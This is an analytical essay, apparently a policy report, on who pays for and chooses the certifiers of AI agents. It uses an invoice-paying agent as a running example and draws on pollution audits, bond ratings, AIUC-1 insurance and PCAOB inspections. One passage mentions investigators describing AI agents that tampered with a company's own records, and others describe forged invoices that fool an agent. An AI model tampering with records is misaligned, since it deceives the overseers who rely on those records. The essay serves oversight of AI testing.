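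The second step lowers q further. 5,000 clean runs would support a failure rate of up to 0.06 percent, and an agent that fails once in 10,000 invoices is well within that limit, so a customer who finds a wrong payment has no reason to suspect the certificate. Only the test records would show that the certifier hid a failure, and the people who hold them gain from keeping quiet. With one customer, nearly 5 percent of such discoveries would have to be traced to the certifier before hiding the failure cost it more than honesty.

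Frequent failures are much harder to hide. An agent that fails three times in 1,000 would make about 60 wrong payments a year at this customer, compared with the 12 that the certificate allows. An investigator could calculate that such an agent had about one chance in three million of completing 5,000 independent runs without a failure. The test invoices may have been easier than the customer's, but the certifier would have to explain the difference.

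The temptation is therefore greatest for rare failures, which tests are already poor at finding. Some of these failures are very expensive, which raises L, but a small certifier can't lose more than it owns.

A certifier can also be lenient without lying. It can test the agent with obvious forgeries, leave out bills split to fit under the payment limit, or accept a scope that excludes the payment tool. The developer would still get its certificate, and every statement in the report would be true, so nobody could expose a false result and q would be close to zero.

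### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on testing paid for by the tested company comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules.

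For those 233 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so replacing dishonest firms with honest ones can't explain all of the improvement.

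The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. This is unusually good evidence for the value of honest testing, because most studies of testers examine only the reports, not whether the tested companies changed anything.

Random assignment made Δ nearly zero, since an auditor could no longer lose a plant by reporting that it polluted. The repeat measurements raised q, and the bonus made an inaccurate reading cost the auditor money. The experiment introduced these changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. A reformer who copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

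### Bond ratings and car inspections

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard and Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had already made the same change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard and Poor's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying Standard and Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

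The increase was concentrated in bonds expected to bring higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality. That pattern suggests a conflict of interest, because a large V makes leniency more attractive and a weak borrower has more to gain from it. But without random assignment, other explanations remain possible, such as issuers giving the agency more information when they paid for ratings. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate, and the comparison with Moody's can't show which agency was right.

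The financial crisis of 2008 showed how much damage inflated ratings can do. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating for a package of mortgages could take it to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Fees were one cause, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once.

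Car inspections provide evidence about Δ. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, presumably because those customers could easily go elsewhere. The state restricts what stations may charge, so they can't simply cut prices to win business, and leniency is one of the few other things they can offer.

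This study infers leniency from pass rates and does not catch individual stations cheating. It still gives reason to doubt that competition improves testing, because competition improves a service in the ways that matter to the customer, and a car owner at an inspection station mostly wants to pass.

### How AI evaluators are paid now

Developers pay the auditors who assess them for AIUC-1. Evaluators of the most advanced models have more varied arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, which may be direct payment, credits for using its models, or another form, and that some decline it. OpenAI says that no payment ever depends on the results.

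That rule bans outright bribes, but it doesn't affect the incentive described above. An assessor who is certain to receive this year's fee may still worry that the company won't hire them next year if their report is harsh.

Other evaluators work without a fee. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit isn't accepting payment for its six weeks at the company. But OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. It also has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access.

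For these evaluators, V consists mainly of access. Transluce hopes to do a second, more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. A research group that needs unreleased models for its work might value that access more than any fee. Transluce has some protection against this pressure. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI refused further access because of a harsh report, outsiders could at least see the order of events.

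Donor funding can also create conflicts of interest, since donors may have a stake in one of the companies or a strong opinion about AI. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

The largest known arrangement is between Anthropic and Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It will fund Accenture's work directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

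Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Such business can matter more than the evaluation fees. Suppose the certifier in the earlier example also had a $10 million partnership with the developer, and a bad report raised the chance of losing it by just 5 percentage points. That would add $500,000 to the expected cost of honesty and raise the break-even value of q from 3 to 13 percent. But a firm of Accenture's size has far more than $5 million to lose if it is caught hiding a danger, so its break-even value could be much lower.

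On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that objected to evaluators having other significant business with AI companies. They also said an embedded evaluator shouldn't belong to or answer to an AI company, or accept payment that depends on its findings, The Straits Times reports. These conditions allow a fixed fee from the tested company, so an evaluator could meet them and still fear losing its next contract.

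Reuters reported in October that Anthropic had also given six METR employees access to its internal systems. If METR and Accenture published separate findings on the same model, readers could compare those of Accenture, which Anthropic pays, with those of METR, which says it takes no funding from AI companies. One comparison wouldn't prove that payment caused any difference, since the two organisations have different skills and access, but a pattern across several models would be informative.

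### Conflicts other than fees

A tester who owns shares in the developer gains when the developer does. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. This rule is fairly easy to enforce because share ownership leaves records.

A possible takeover is harder to deal with, because a ban on shareholdings wouldn't cover an offer that nobody has made yet. Mowshowitz relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the reported price shows that a developer could offer an assessor's owners far more than any testing fee.

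Consulting creates a different problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it assesses. If a certifier had designed the purchasing agent's check for duplicate invoices, failing the agent would mean admitting its own design didn't work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells both audits and guidance on certification. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit.

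People also move between AI companies and the organizations that test them. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI before she left in 2022. Barnes says she was one of the company's most openly critical employees, so a former job can make an evaluator harsh as well as lenient. Hoping for a future job at an AI company may be the bigger danger, because it gives an evaluator a reason not to offend that company.

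Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. Long cooling-off periods would be a burden in a field this small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Personal ties are the hardest to write rules for. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. The investigators' report also reflected badly on OpenAI, since it described agents that had tampered with the company's own records. The marriage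 is a good reason for disclosure but weak evidence that the findings were biased.

Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger. Sharing that view would probably make an evaluator too alarmed rather than too lenient, but it could still distort a report. Kalkar and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how to measure ideological conflicts.

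METR told NPR that its new policy on conflicts of interest balances "required skills and potential bias". A certifier of purchasing agents could be stricter. Many accountants and fraud investigators have never worked for an AI company, so the certifier could exclude people with close ties to one from at least the accounting and fraud work.

### Why client-paid testing can still work

Defenders of client-pays testing mostly argue that L is large. In the illustration, $5 million equals the future fees from ten clients of the same size. A certifier with 200 such clients would lose $100 million if a scandal drove them all away, and its break-even q would be only 0.15 percent. On this reasoning, a large certifier should be more honest than a startup with ten clients.

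Evaluators of the most advanced models can't spread their risk across many clients, because only a handful of companies build such models. An evaluator with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its business if one leaves. A certifier of ordinary business agents has many more potential clients, so it can more easily refuse one.

The threat of lawsuits and professional discipline also raises L. A deployer that lost money after relying on a false certificate might sue the certifier. An accountant who knowingly signs a false SOC 2 report can lose the licence to practise, and no client's fee is likely to make up for that. Desai argues that her profession has spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and the review of auditors' work. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but AI evaluators do lack equivalent standards. As she points out, the White House accord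 calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence requires.

The financial audit is the best example in defence of letting tested companies pay their testers. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and investors still rely on the results. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive has to issue a warning, which can frighten off lenders, so a company in financial distress has a strong reason to want a lenient auditor. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied such companies in the United States and found no significant link between the fees a company paid and its auditor's willingness to issue the warning. The paper suggested that auditors cared more about their reputations and the risk of lawsuits than about the fees.

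A few disastrous cases may not show up in an average like this. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for services other than auditing. That was well under 1 percent of Andersen's revenue of about $9 billion, so Andersen could easily have afforded to lose the client. It still approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and the scandal destroyed the firm in 2002.

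The condition explains Andersen's behaviour better if it is applied to the people who handled the account. Enron mattered far more to those partners' careers than to the firm, while most of the loss fell on thousands of colleagues who had never worked on the audit. A large certifier therefore needs to keep the person who sells to a developer from deciding whether that developer's agent passes. After Enron, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors rather than rely on reputation.

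### How much of this applies to AI agents

Pollution audits, bond ratings and car inspections are very different services, but testers in all three seem to have been more lenient when a dissatisfied client could take its money elsewhere. Agent certifiers would probably respond to the same incentive, but nobody has measured how often they issue false passes. The Gujarat figures would be a poor estimate, because that system had been corrupt for years before the experiment.

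Gujarat's plants were required by law to have an audit, whereas in most places a developer that dislikes its assigned certifier can do without a certificate. The plants also had a regulator that could punish heavy polluters, which gave them a reason to clean up once the readings were accurate. An accurate report on the purchasing agent would have a similar effect only if buyers, insurers or a regulator acted on it.

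The New York result applies best where several certifiers assess agents against the same standard. Under AIUC-1, a developer can choose among auditors, but AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so changing auditors wouldn't make those tests easier. The developer could still choose a different certification. Competition between certifications might be worse than competition among inspection stations, which had to apply limits set by the government. A certifier that owns its standard can attract clients by lowering the requirements, without falsifying any results.

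A rating agency can help a client by moving its bond up one grade, but a certificate is usually pass or fail, so a certifier that wants to help a client has to hide a failure or make the test easier. Making the test easier is safer, which suggests that researchers looking for bias among agent certifiers should examine the scope and difficulty of the tests as well as the results. They could check whether certifiers test their largest clients more narrowly, much as Jiang and colleagues checked whether higher fees went with higher ratings.

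Repeating a measurement should be easier with agents than it was in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions could change before the second team arrived. If a certifier keeps an exact copy of the purchasing agent and of every test invoice, a second laboratory can repeat the test months later. Runs will differ by chance, so a single extra failure would prove little. But if the certifier reported no failures in 5,000 runs and the second laboratory found 40, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

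## Other ways to pay and assign testers

A second laboratory could expose a lenient certifier by repeating its tests, but neither the developer nor the certifier has much reason to pay for the repeat. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that companies would pay into. An administrator separate from both developers and certifiers would assign testers, order repeat tests and pay the testers from the fund.

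### A compulsory pooled fund

Suppose a law brought the purchasing agent under this scheme. Its developer would pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much testing its products are likely to need. The administrator would invite approved testers to bid by submitting test plans that specify the version, the methods and the evidence they want to see. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans and compare prices only among the rest. If several testers qualified, it would choose by rotation or competition. The developer could object that a tester had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose its own tester.

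The tester would receive its fee in stages, for example when it delivered evidence that others could inspect, and the amount wouldn't depend on the verdict. The developer and the body that approves testers would see the full report. A deployer would get the findings about its own setup, and the public would get a short statement of the scope, result and limitations. The administrator would see no findings, which would make it harder to reward testers for convenient ones.

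Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original tester could block its use. If the developer corrected a fault, the original tester would retest the agent and check that the correction hadn't broken anything else. If the developer disputed the finding, the administrator would use the reserve to hire a tester that had no part in the first evaluation. Anything still unresolved would stay visible in the record.

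The reserve matters because an assigned tester on a fixed fee can save money by doing less work, even though it can't win clients by being lenient. Suppose a tester could save $40,000 by rewording old invoice templates when it should have hired fraud specialists, and would lose $1 million in future assignments if caught. The shortcut is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 4 percent. If a repeat test exposes the shortcut half the time, the administrator has to repeat more than 8 percent of all tests to deter it, which would add roughly 8 percent to the testing bill. These amounts are invented, but they suggest that a reserve can deter shortcuts without doubling the cost.

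Under the fund, testers would no longer depend on developers, but they would all depend on one administrator and on the body that reviews their work. If that body came to dislike strict testers, it could give them low ratings, and they would get fewer assignments. Bidding also takes time, so the developer may release a new version before the committee chooses a tester. For common products such as purchasing agents, the administrator could approve test plans and prices once a year, so that each new version would only need to be assigned to a tester.

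### Precedents for the fund

The closest precedent for collecting the money is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Listed companies and broker-dealers must pay it a fee, and those that refuse face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, oversees its budget. But the fee pays only for inspecting auditors, and each listed company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. The PCAOB shows that a government can make an industry pay for supervision, but not that an administrator can assign thousands of audits well.

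Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992. No company can pick a more lenient reviewer, but the industry has some influence over the agency. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. A fund for AI testing would be open to the same kind of influence if its budget regularly came up for renewal.

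The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor industry. One committee selects and oversees the research, and a separate one reviews the results, so the funders control neither. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths and that industry critics had attacked. The reanalysis largely confirmed their findings, which is a good sign that the institute is independent of carmakers.

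However, the institute answers scientific questions that concern a whole industry, and doesn't decide whether one company's car may go on sale. A sponsor has less to lose from any single result than a developer whose agent might fail. Joint funding would probably suit shared work best, such as writing new invoice templates or checking whether simulated tests predict real errors. It could also fail if either the government or the industry withdrew its share.

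Companies can set up a fund without a law. Meta uses a trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. The trust initially received $130 million over six years. Meta can't take that money back, and it can't dismiss a board member without the trustees' consent. But the board needs further payments to continue, and Meta decides whether to make them. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in an agreement under which clothing brands jointly pay for factory safety programmes, since brands choose whether to sign up.

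### Assignment by lot or rota

An administrator can assign testers without handling the money. The developer would pay a fixed fee directly to its assigned certifier. Random assignment was one of the changes that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Britain has a looser version of this in financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays.

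A rota is simple, but a developer that knows which certifier comes next can time its application to get a lenient one. A lottery prevents this only if the developer has to accept the draw. Suppose one of three certifiers is lenient, and a developer may withdraw and apply again. Within three draws, it has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, chance of getting the lenient certifier at least once. The administrator should keep a developer with the certifier it first drew, or at least publish every withdrawal.

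A lottery also gives careless certifiers as much work as careful ones. The administrator could instead give a larger share of the draws to certifiers whose results hold up in repeat tests. That would restore a reason to do good work, though someone would have to score the certifiers.

The United States came close to assigning credit-rating agencies to issuers after the 2008 financial crisis. Senator Al Franken proposed a board, under the SEC, that would choose which agency gave the first rating to each new package of loans. Investors' representatives would have held a majority on the board, which could have chosen agencies by lottery, rota or past performance. Investors would still have seen the ratings, and issuers would still have paid for them and could have bought additional ones.

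The Senate approved the amendment in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35. In the final Dodd-Frank Act, House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a requirement that the SEC study the idea and create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. In its December 2012 report, the SEC described several options and recommended a public discussion, which it held in May 2013. It adopted other rules on rating agencies in 2014 but never set up the board.

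Opponents, including the largest agencies, argued that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve its ratings. They also warned that investors might take an assigned rating as the government's endorsement, and that the board would struggle to tell which agencies were accurate. The law's form probably mattered as much as these arguments. It required a system only if the SEC decided one was needed, so the SEC could end the proposal by doing nothing.

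A tester's accuracy is easier to judge for agents than for bonds. A bond may take years to default, and a single default doesn't prove that its rating was wrong, but an administrator can have another laboratory repeat a test of the purchasing agent within weeks. The worry about endorsement applies equally to agents, since a deployer might check fewer payments if it believed that the government had picked the tester.

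### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC offers insurance as a remedy for lenient testing. It writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. The developer chooses AIUC and pays it a yearly fee of five to six figures. Insurers charge a separate premium, which Insurance Journal (2025) reports depends on the audit results. The developer gets the report and can show it to buyers.

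According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security researcher Zack Korman argues that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC decides how hard it is to pass, and it earns more when more agents pass because it can then sell insurance for them as well. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before 2008. AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, a model developer. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic and that one of Anthropic's founders is an investor in AIUC.

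AIUC also helps repair the agents it tests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host had invested in the company, Kvist said that the first round of tests finds failure rates of up to 25 percent for some kinds of attack, and that these rates often fall by 90 percent after AIUC helps the developer add safeguards. A drop from 25 to 2.5 percent would still let one attack in 40 succeed. This help is useful to customers, but it means that AIUC judges safeguards it helped choose. For its smallest customer, which had two or three employees when they began, AIUC helped put the required measures in place.

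The founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Kvist said Moody's lost nothing directly when its ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC would have "skin in the game". His co-founder Rajiv Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on those policies. After large losses it would earn much less or nothing, and the insurers might stop working with it.

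### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC would not pay the claims. Kvist told VentureBeat that the policies would be backed by "the balance sheets of the big insurers". Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, points out in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that risking a commission is different from covering the losses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AIUC expects $3 million this year in profit-based pay from 100 policies. It suspects that one agent has a fault with a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 million claim, which would wipe out that pay. Passing the agent would cost the insurers $200,000 on average and AIUC $60,000, so AIUC has a reason to fail the agent, but a weaker one than the insurers have. After one such claim, AIUC would have no profit-based pay left to lose that year, while the insurers would have to pay the next claim in full. AIUC might worry more about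 losing its insurers altogether.

This incentive also depends on developers buying the insurance. Kvist says that the companies interested in certificates and in insurance "overlap a lot". But if a certified developer doesn't buy a policy, no claim can reduce AIUC's pay when the developer's agent fails. A buyer reassured by the founders' reply should therefore ask whether the agent is insured.

### What the policies cover

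According to AI News, ElevenLabs' insurance for its voice agents covers risks such as false statements, leaked data and unauthorised actions. AIUC doesn't appear to have published the wording of its policies, so outsiders can't tell what they exclude. For the purchasing agent, a buyer would need to know whether the policy still applies after the developer changes the model, and whether it covers a supplier's losses as well as the deployer's. If the insurer can refuse such claims, it has less reason to require tests for the faults that cause them.

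Agent insurance matters more as it becomes less certain that other policies cover AI risks. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers used to cover these risks by default because their policies never mentioned AI. Some insurers are now clarifying that cover, and others are broadly excluding AI.

AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Armilla AI, a rival that also combines assessment with insurance, offers up to $25 million. Either limit is ample for one customer of the purchasing agent, since the 12 wrong payments a year that 5,000 clean runs can't rule out would cost at most $60,000. But suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, and a fraudster finds an invoice wording that fools the agent into making 20 payments of just under $5,000 for each customer. The loss would be nearly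 $100 million, about twice AIUC's limit.

Insurers normally rely on losses being mostly unrelated, so that premiums from many customers pay for the losses of a few. But agents built on the same model may all fail in the same week. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of such linked losses and suggests that policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

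No private policy could cover the worst harms feared from advanced AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 320,000 times AIUC's limit. An insurer would go bankrupt whether it faced a loss of $1 trillion or $16 trillion, so it has little reason to price the difference. Weil, who favours insurance, concedes that for these risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Kvist suggests that the government could cover losses above a cap, as it does for American nuclear plants.

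### Setting a price without loss data

Dattani's answer to the missing claims history is to use test results as a substitute. If an agent leaks data in a certain share of attacks, insurers can combine that share with what they already know about the cost of a leak. But the expected yearly loss is

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

and an adversarial test measures only the chance of success. Suppose 1 percent of forged invoices fool the purchasing agent and each costs $4,000. A deployer that receives 20 forgeries a year should expect to lose $800, and one that receives 2,000 should expect to lose $80,000. The insurer has to get the number of forgeries from somewhere else, such as records of fraud against human clerks, and fraudsters may try more often once they learn that an agent reads the invoices.

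AIUC's combined roles make this problem worse. If its tests are too easy, premiums will be too low, and the insurers will find out only when claims arrive. They can limit their losses by charging more when there is little evidence. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites, cyber-attacks and nuclear reactors before any of them had a long record of losses. Kvist adds that a company deploying an agent already has to guess the risk, and is probably worse at it than an insurer.

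Dattani also proposes policies that pay an agreed sum when a defined event occurs. For the purchasing agent, the event could be a payment to an account not on the approved list. The bank statement would settle most claims without a court case, and each claim would add to the loss data. But the agreed sum might not match what the deployer lost.

### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, inspect their work, or refuse claims from those who break the terms. But critics have found cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged box-checking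 by customers.

Trout works at AIUC, which didn't fund the research, and one of his conclusions is unfavourable to its present business. He finds that insurance has much less potential to reduce harm where the risks are small or where a product injures its own buyer, because buyers already press sellers to be careful. Wrong payments by the purchasing agent mostly fit that description. He sees more potential in insuring against catastrophes that harm outsiders, and recommends a compulsory scheme for the major AI developers, run by a specialised insurer that they might own jointly.

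Weil would also make insurance compulsory for the leading developers. The insurer would collect the premium and either assess the developer itself or hire a testing firm. That firm would work for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. This is cleaner than AIUC's arrangement, in which the developer hires the tester. Weil would require the insurer to disclose its risk assessments and make it liable for false ones. The government would set the minimum cover, check that insurers can pay, and directly oversee the catastrophic risks that premiums don't reflect.

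### Buyers, donors and taxpayers

Companies that buy AI purchasing agents could pay for the tests, as bond investors once paid for ratings. They would pick the tester, and they want to know about faults before they buy. A $300,000 test is too expensive for most companies, but 100 of them could share it for $3,000 each. Each would prefer to let the others pay, so the group would have to keep the report from non-members, including suppliers and the public. The group would also need the developer's permission to see anything beyond the product on sale.

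Donors already support some evaluators of advanced models, including METR. The evaluator usually decides what to test and tries to publish the results, subject to the access terms it negotiates. But donors can stop giving, and those worried about catastrophes are unlikely to pay for tests of invoice software.

Governments can pay for testing with taxpayers' money. A public laboratory can do the tests or hire private firms, and an agency decides who sees the results. No developer can threaten to withhold its fee. But a legislature can cut the budget, a minister may prefer a result that favours a domestic company, and public pay scales make it hard to recruit specialists. Kalkar and colleagues also object that taxpayers would bear costs that AI companies create.

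### The options compared

The ratings below are judgments, because nobody has tried most of these arrangements on AI agents.

| Who pays and who chooses | Independence from the developer | Cost | Speed | Specialist staff | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and chooses | Weak | Low: one fee | Fast | Can pay market rates | Low |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Strong, if the administrator is sound | Higher: tests, repeats and administration | Slower, unless plans are approved in advance | Can pay market rates | Medium: public bodies set the fees |
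| Developer pays, lottery chooses | Strong, if it can't draw again | Fairly low | Fast once a list exists | Good, but skill earns little unless it affects the draw | Medium: somebody controls the list |
| Government and industry share the cost | Fairly strong | Medium | Slow, better for research | Good | Medium to high |
| AIUC's combined model | Mixed: developer's fees on one side, insurers' losses on the other | Fee plus premium | Fast | Good | Low |
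| Insurer pays and chooses | Strong for losses it covers | Part of the premium | Fairly fast | Good | Low, higher if the law requires cover |
| Buyers | Strong | High alone, low if shared | Slow to organise | Good only for large groups | Low |
| Donors | Strong on fees, weaker on access | Free to the developer | Varies | Good, but scarce | Low, though donors have their own priorities |
| Taxpayers | Strong | Falls on the public | Often slow | Hard to recruit | High |

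The case for the pooled fund is strongest for the most advanced models, because their testers have too few clients to risk losing one and the possible harm is too large for any insurer to price. But the fund requires a law, and one written for the developers of those models might not cover a small firm that sells AI purchasing agents.

Insurers could improve the testing of ordinary agents. Those that cover the losses on AIUC's policies could send a random sample of certified agents to a laboratory they choose, pay for the tests out of the premiums, and compare the results with AIUC's. Neither AIUC nor the developers would know in advance which agents the insurers would pick.

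## Who supervises the certifiers, and what the law requires

For most products, an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, supervises certifiers and laboratories by checking whether they are competent and impartial. Governments usually add some supervision where a certificate has legal force. An insurer could also supervise a certifier of AI agents by sending certified agents to a second laboratory.

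### What accreditors look at

Accreditors judge product certifiers against the international standard ISO/IEC 17065. An accredited certifier of AI purchasing agents couldn't design or sell the agents it certifies, or advise their developers on how to build them. Whoever evaluates an agent can't also decide whether to certify it. The certifier must also investigate complaints and act if a developer misuses a certificate, for example by attaching it to a version of the agent with an untested payment tool.

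ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate its methods, estimate how uncertain its results are, and compare them with other laboratories' results where it can. An accreditor that took the standard seriously would object if a laboratory ran 100 variants of each of 50 invoice templates but reported the 0.06 percent limit that applies to 5,000 independent runs.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It specifies what their auditors need to know about AI and how to work out the length of an audit. This lowers the chance that an unqualified auditor issues the certificate, but the certificate still covers only the company's procedures.

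Accreditors visit a certifier's offices, read a sample of its files and watch some of its audits. They can find out that the certifier employs nobody who understands invoice fraud, or that its sales manager signs the certificates. They are less likely to notice that a test is too easy, because they rarely repeat the test themselves. The certifier also knows when an accreditor is watching, and may take more care that day.

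Validating a test method is hard for AI because there are few references with known results. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can check its method against a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody supplies an AI purchasing agent with a known failure rate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditor could create a reference by planting faults in a copy of an agent and asking every certifier to test it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for individual evaluators, modelled on the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories take.

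Certifiers pay their accreditors, so accreditation has the same conflict of interest as testing paid for by the client. EU law allows each country only one national accreditation body, which makes it hard for a certifier to look for a lenient one. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete. Buyers should also ask who accredited an auditor, because AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, and an "accredited" AIUC-1 auditor may not have satisfied anyone else.

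### Reopening finished audits

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, goes further than most accreditors. Its inspectors select a firm's completed audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They record a serious deficiency if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. PCAOB staff report that inspectors found at least one such deficiency in 34 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40 percent in 2022, 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The rate for the four largest US firms was 20 percent in 2024.

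This doesn't mean that two in five companies published false accounts, because an auditor can skip necessary work on accounts that happen to be right. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky. But these were experienced, registered firms that knew an inspector might come. A supervisor who had checked only their staff and procedures would probably have missed many of the deficiencies.

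Inspections work only if the firm can't predict which audits the inspectors will open. KPMG hired several people from the PCAOB and used confidential lists they had obtained to learn which of its audits were due for inspection. Staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC.

An inspector of agent certifiers could choose certificates at random and rerun the tests, if the certifier had kept a copy of the agent. If the agent runs only on the developer's computers, the developer would have to keep the copy. Financial inspectors have no equivalent check, because a company's financial year can't be repeated.

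The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies in a firm's audits without naming the clients. If it criticises the firm's quality controls, it publishes that criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year, which gives the firm a reason to fix it quickly. A supervisor of agent certifiers could treat weak procedures the same way, but a year would be too long to hide a false certificate that deployers were still relying on.

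### The implants that passed inspection

An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to sell the implants across the EU. In March 2010 French government inspectors discovered the fraud, and the authorities took the implants off the market.

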